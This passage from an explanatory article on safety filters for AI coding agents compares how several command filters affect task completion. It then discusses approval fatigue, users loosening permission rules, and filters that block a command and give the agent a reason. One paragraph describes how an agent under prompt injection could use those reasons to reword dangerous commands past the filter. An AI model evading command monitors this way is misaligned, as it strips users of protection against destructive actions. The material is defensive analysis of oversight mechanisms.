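| Keyword filter | 170 | 3 | 191 | 5 | 1.71 |
| CARE without the judge | 167 | 7 | 193 | 16 | 1.74 |
| CARE with the judge | 171 | 1 | 196 | 4 | 1.70 |
| Qwen3-Coder with a list of dangers | 150 | 44 | 173 | 176 | 2.11 |
| Granite Guardian | 110 | 131 | 148 | 529 | 2.86 |

When the agent had five turns, it completed as many tasks under full CARE as with no filter. The keyword filter blocked five commands, and the agent completed five fewer tasks with it. Differences this small could be due to chance, so the test doesn't show that either filter is better for the agent's work.

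The agent completed fewer tasks under both of the language models that check every command. Under Granite Guardian, IBM's model for detecting harmful text, it used 69% more turns than with no filter and still completed 48 fewer tasks. The extra turns recovered some of the lost work, since the agent completed 62 fewer tasks when it had only one attempt. Extra turns did not help under Qwen3-Coder, where the agent completed 22 fewer tasks with one attempt and 23 fewer with five turns.

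Without a filter, the agent needed fewer than two turns on average for these tasks, so the results may understate how much false positives would disrupt a session that lasts for hours.

### Approval fatigue

A filter can prompt the user for approval instead of blocking a command. Harmless commands then run after a short delay, but each prompt takes some of the user's attention. In its post on Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most of these prompts with a reviewing model, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, a figure it put at 97% in a later announcement. The post calls the result approval fatigue, meaning people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

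If 97% of prompts concern harmless commands, a careful user should approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because each tester saw one command that was clearly dangerous. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, including about 17% of those shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, though, and might have been more careful with files they cared about.

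If real users were no more attentive than the testers, a good filter that asked about commands instead of blocking them would let through most of the dangerous ones it detected. In the example of 10,000 commands, full CARE would ask about 166, of which 76 are dangerous, and the user would stop about 10 of those 76. The keyword filter has a much lower detection rate, but it would stop 17 dangerous commands if it blocked them outright.

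Frequent prompts also lead people to weaken the filter. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any Python program, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. Chen and Lin, who studied denylists, conclude that the list of commands needing approval "largely regresses into an allowlist".

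False positives can lower the detection rate when users work around them. The only workaround AndersHeie found for the prompts about quotation marks was a rule that allows every shell command, and that rule also stops the prompts about dangerous commands.

### Blocking, asking or giving a reason

A filter in doubt can also block the command and send the model a reason, so that the agent can try something else without waiting for a person:

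| Response | If the command is harmless | If the command is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Block without a reason | The agent has to guess what to change, or gives up | The command does not run |
| Ask a person | The command runs after a delay | The command runs if the person approves it out of habit |
| Block and return a reason | The agent can look for another way to do the work | The command does not run, but the agent learns what triggered the block |

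runok lets the author of a deny rule add a message and a suggested replacement. In its example, the filter blocks `git push --force`, which can overwrite other people's work, and suggests `git push --force-with-lease`, which stops if the branch on the server has changed unexpectedly. Users of Claude Code can do something similar with a hook, a program of their own that runs before a command. When a hook blocks an action, Claude Code passes the hook's message to the model as feedback, according to Anthropic's guide.

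Anthropic's auto mode works this way by default. When the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. The reviewing model wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If each error ended the session, this would be a serious problem in long sessions, but Anthropic says the agent usually needs only one retry after an error.

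Giving the agent a reason for a block is especially useful when the filter has failed closed. If the agent is told that the filter can't analyse a loop, it can write the commands out one by one. A keyword filter's reason is less helpful when the agent has only mentioned a forbidden phrase, as in a commit message. The agent can reword the commit message to avoid the phrase, but the new wording describes the change less precisely.

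An agent that is trying to do harm, such as one controlled by a prompt injection, could also use the reason given for each block to rewrite its command in a form that the filter does not cover. Auto mode therefore limits the number of attempts. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and defers to the user. If the session is unattended, it ends the session.

In Claude Code, a user who refuses a command can also give a reason in a comment, and the agent receives it and continues working. If the user refuses without a comment, the agent normally stops and waits.
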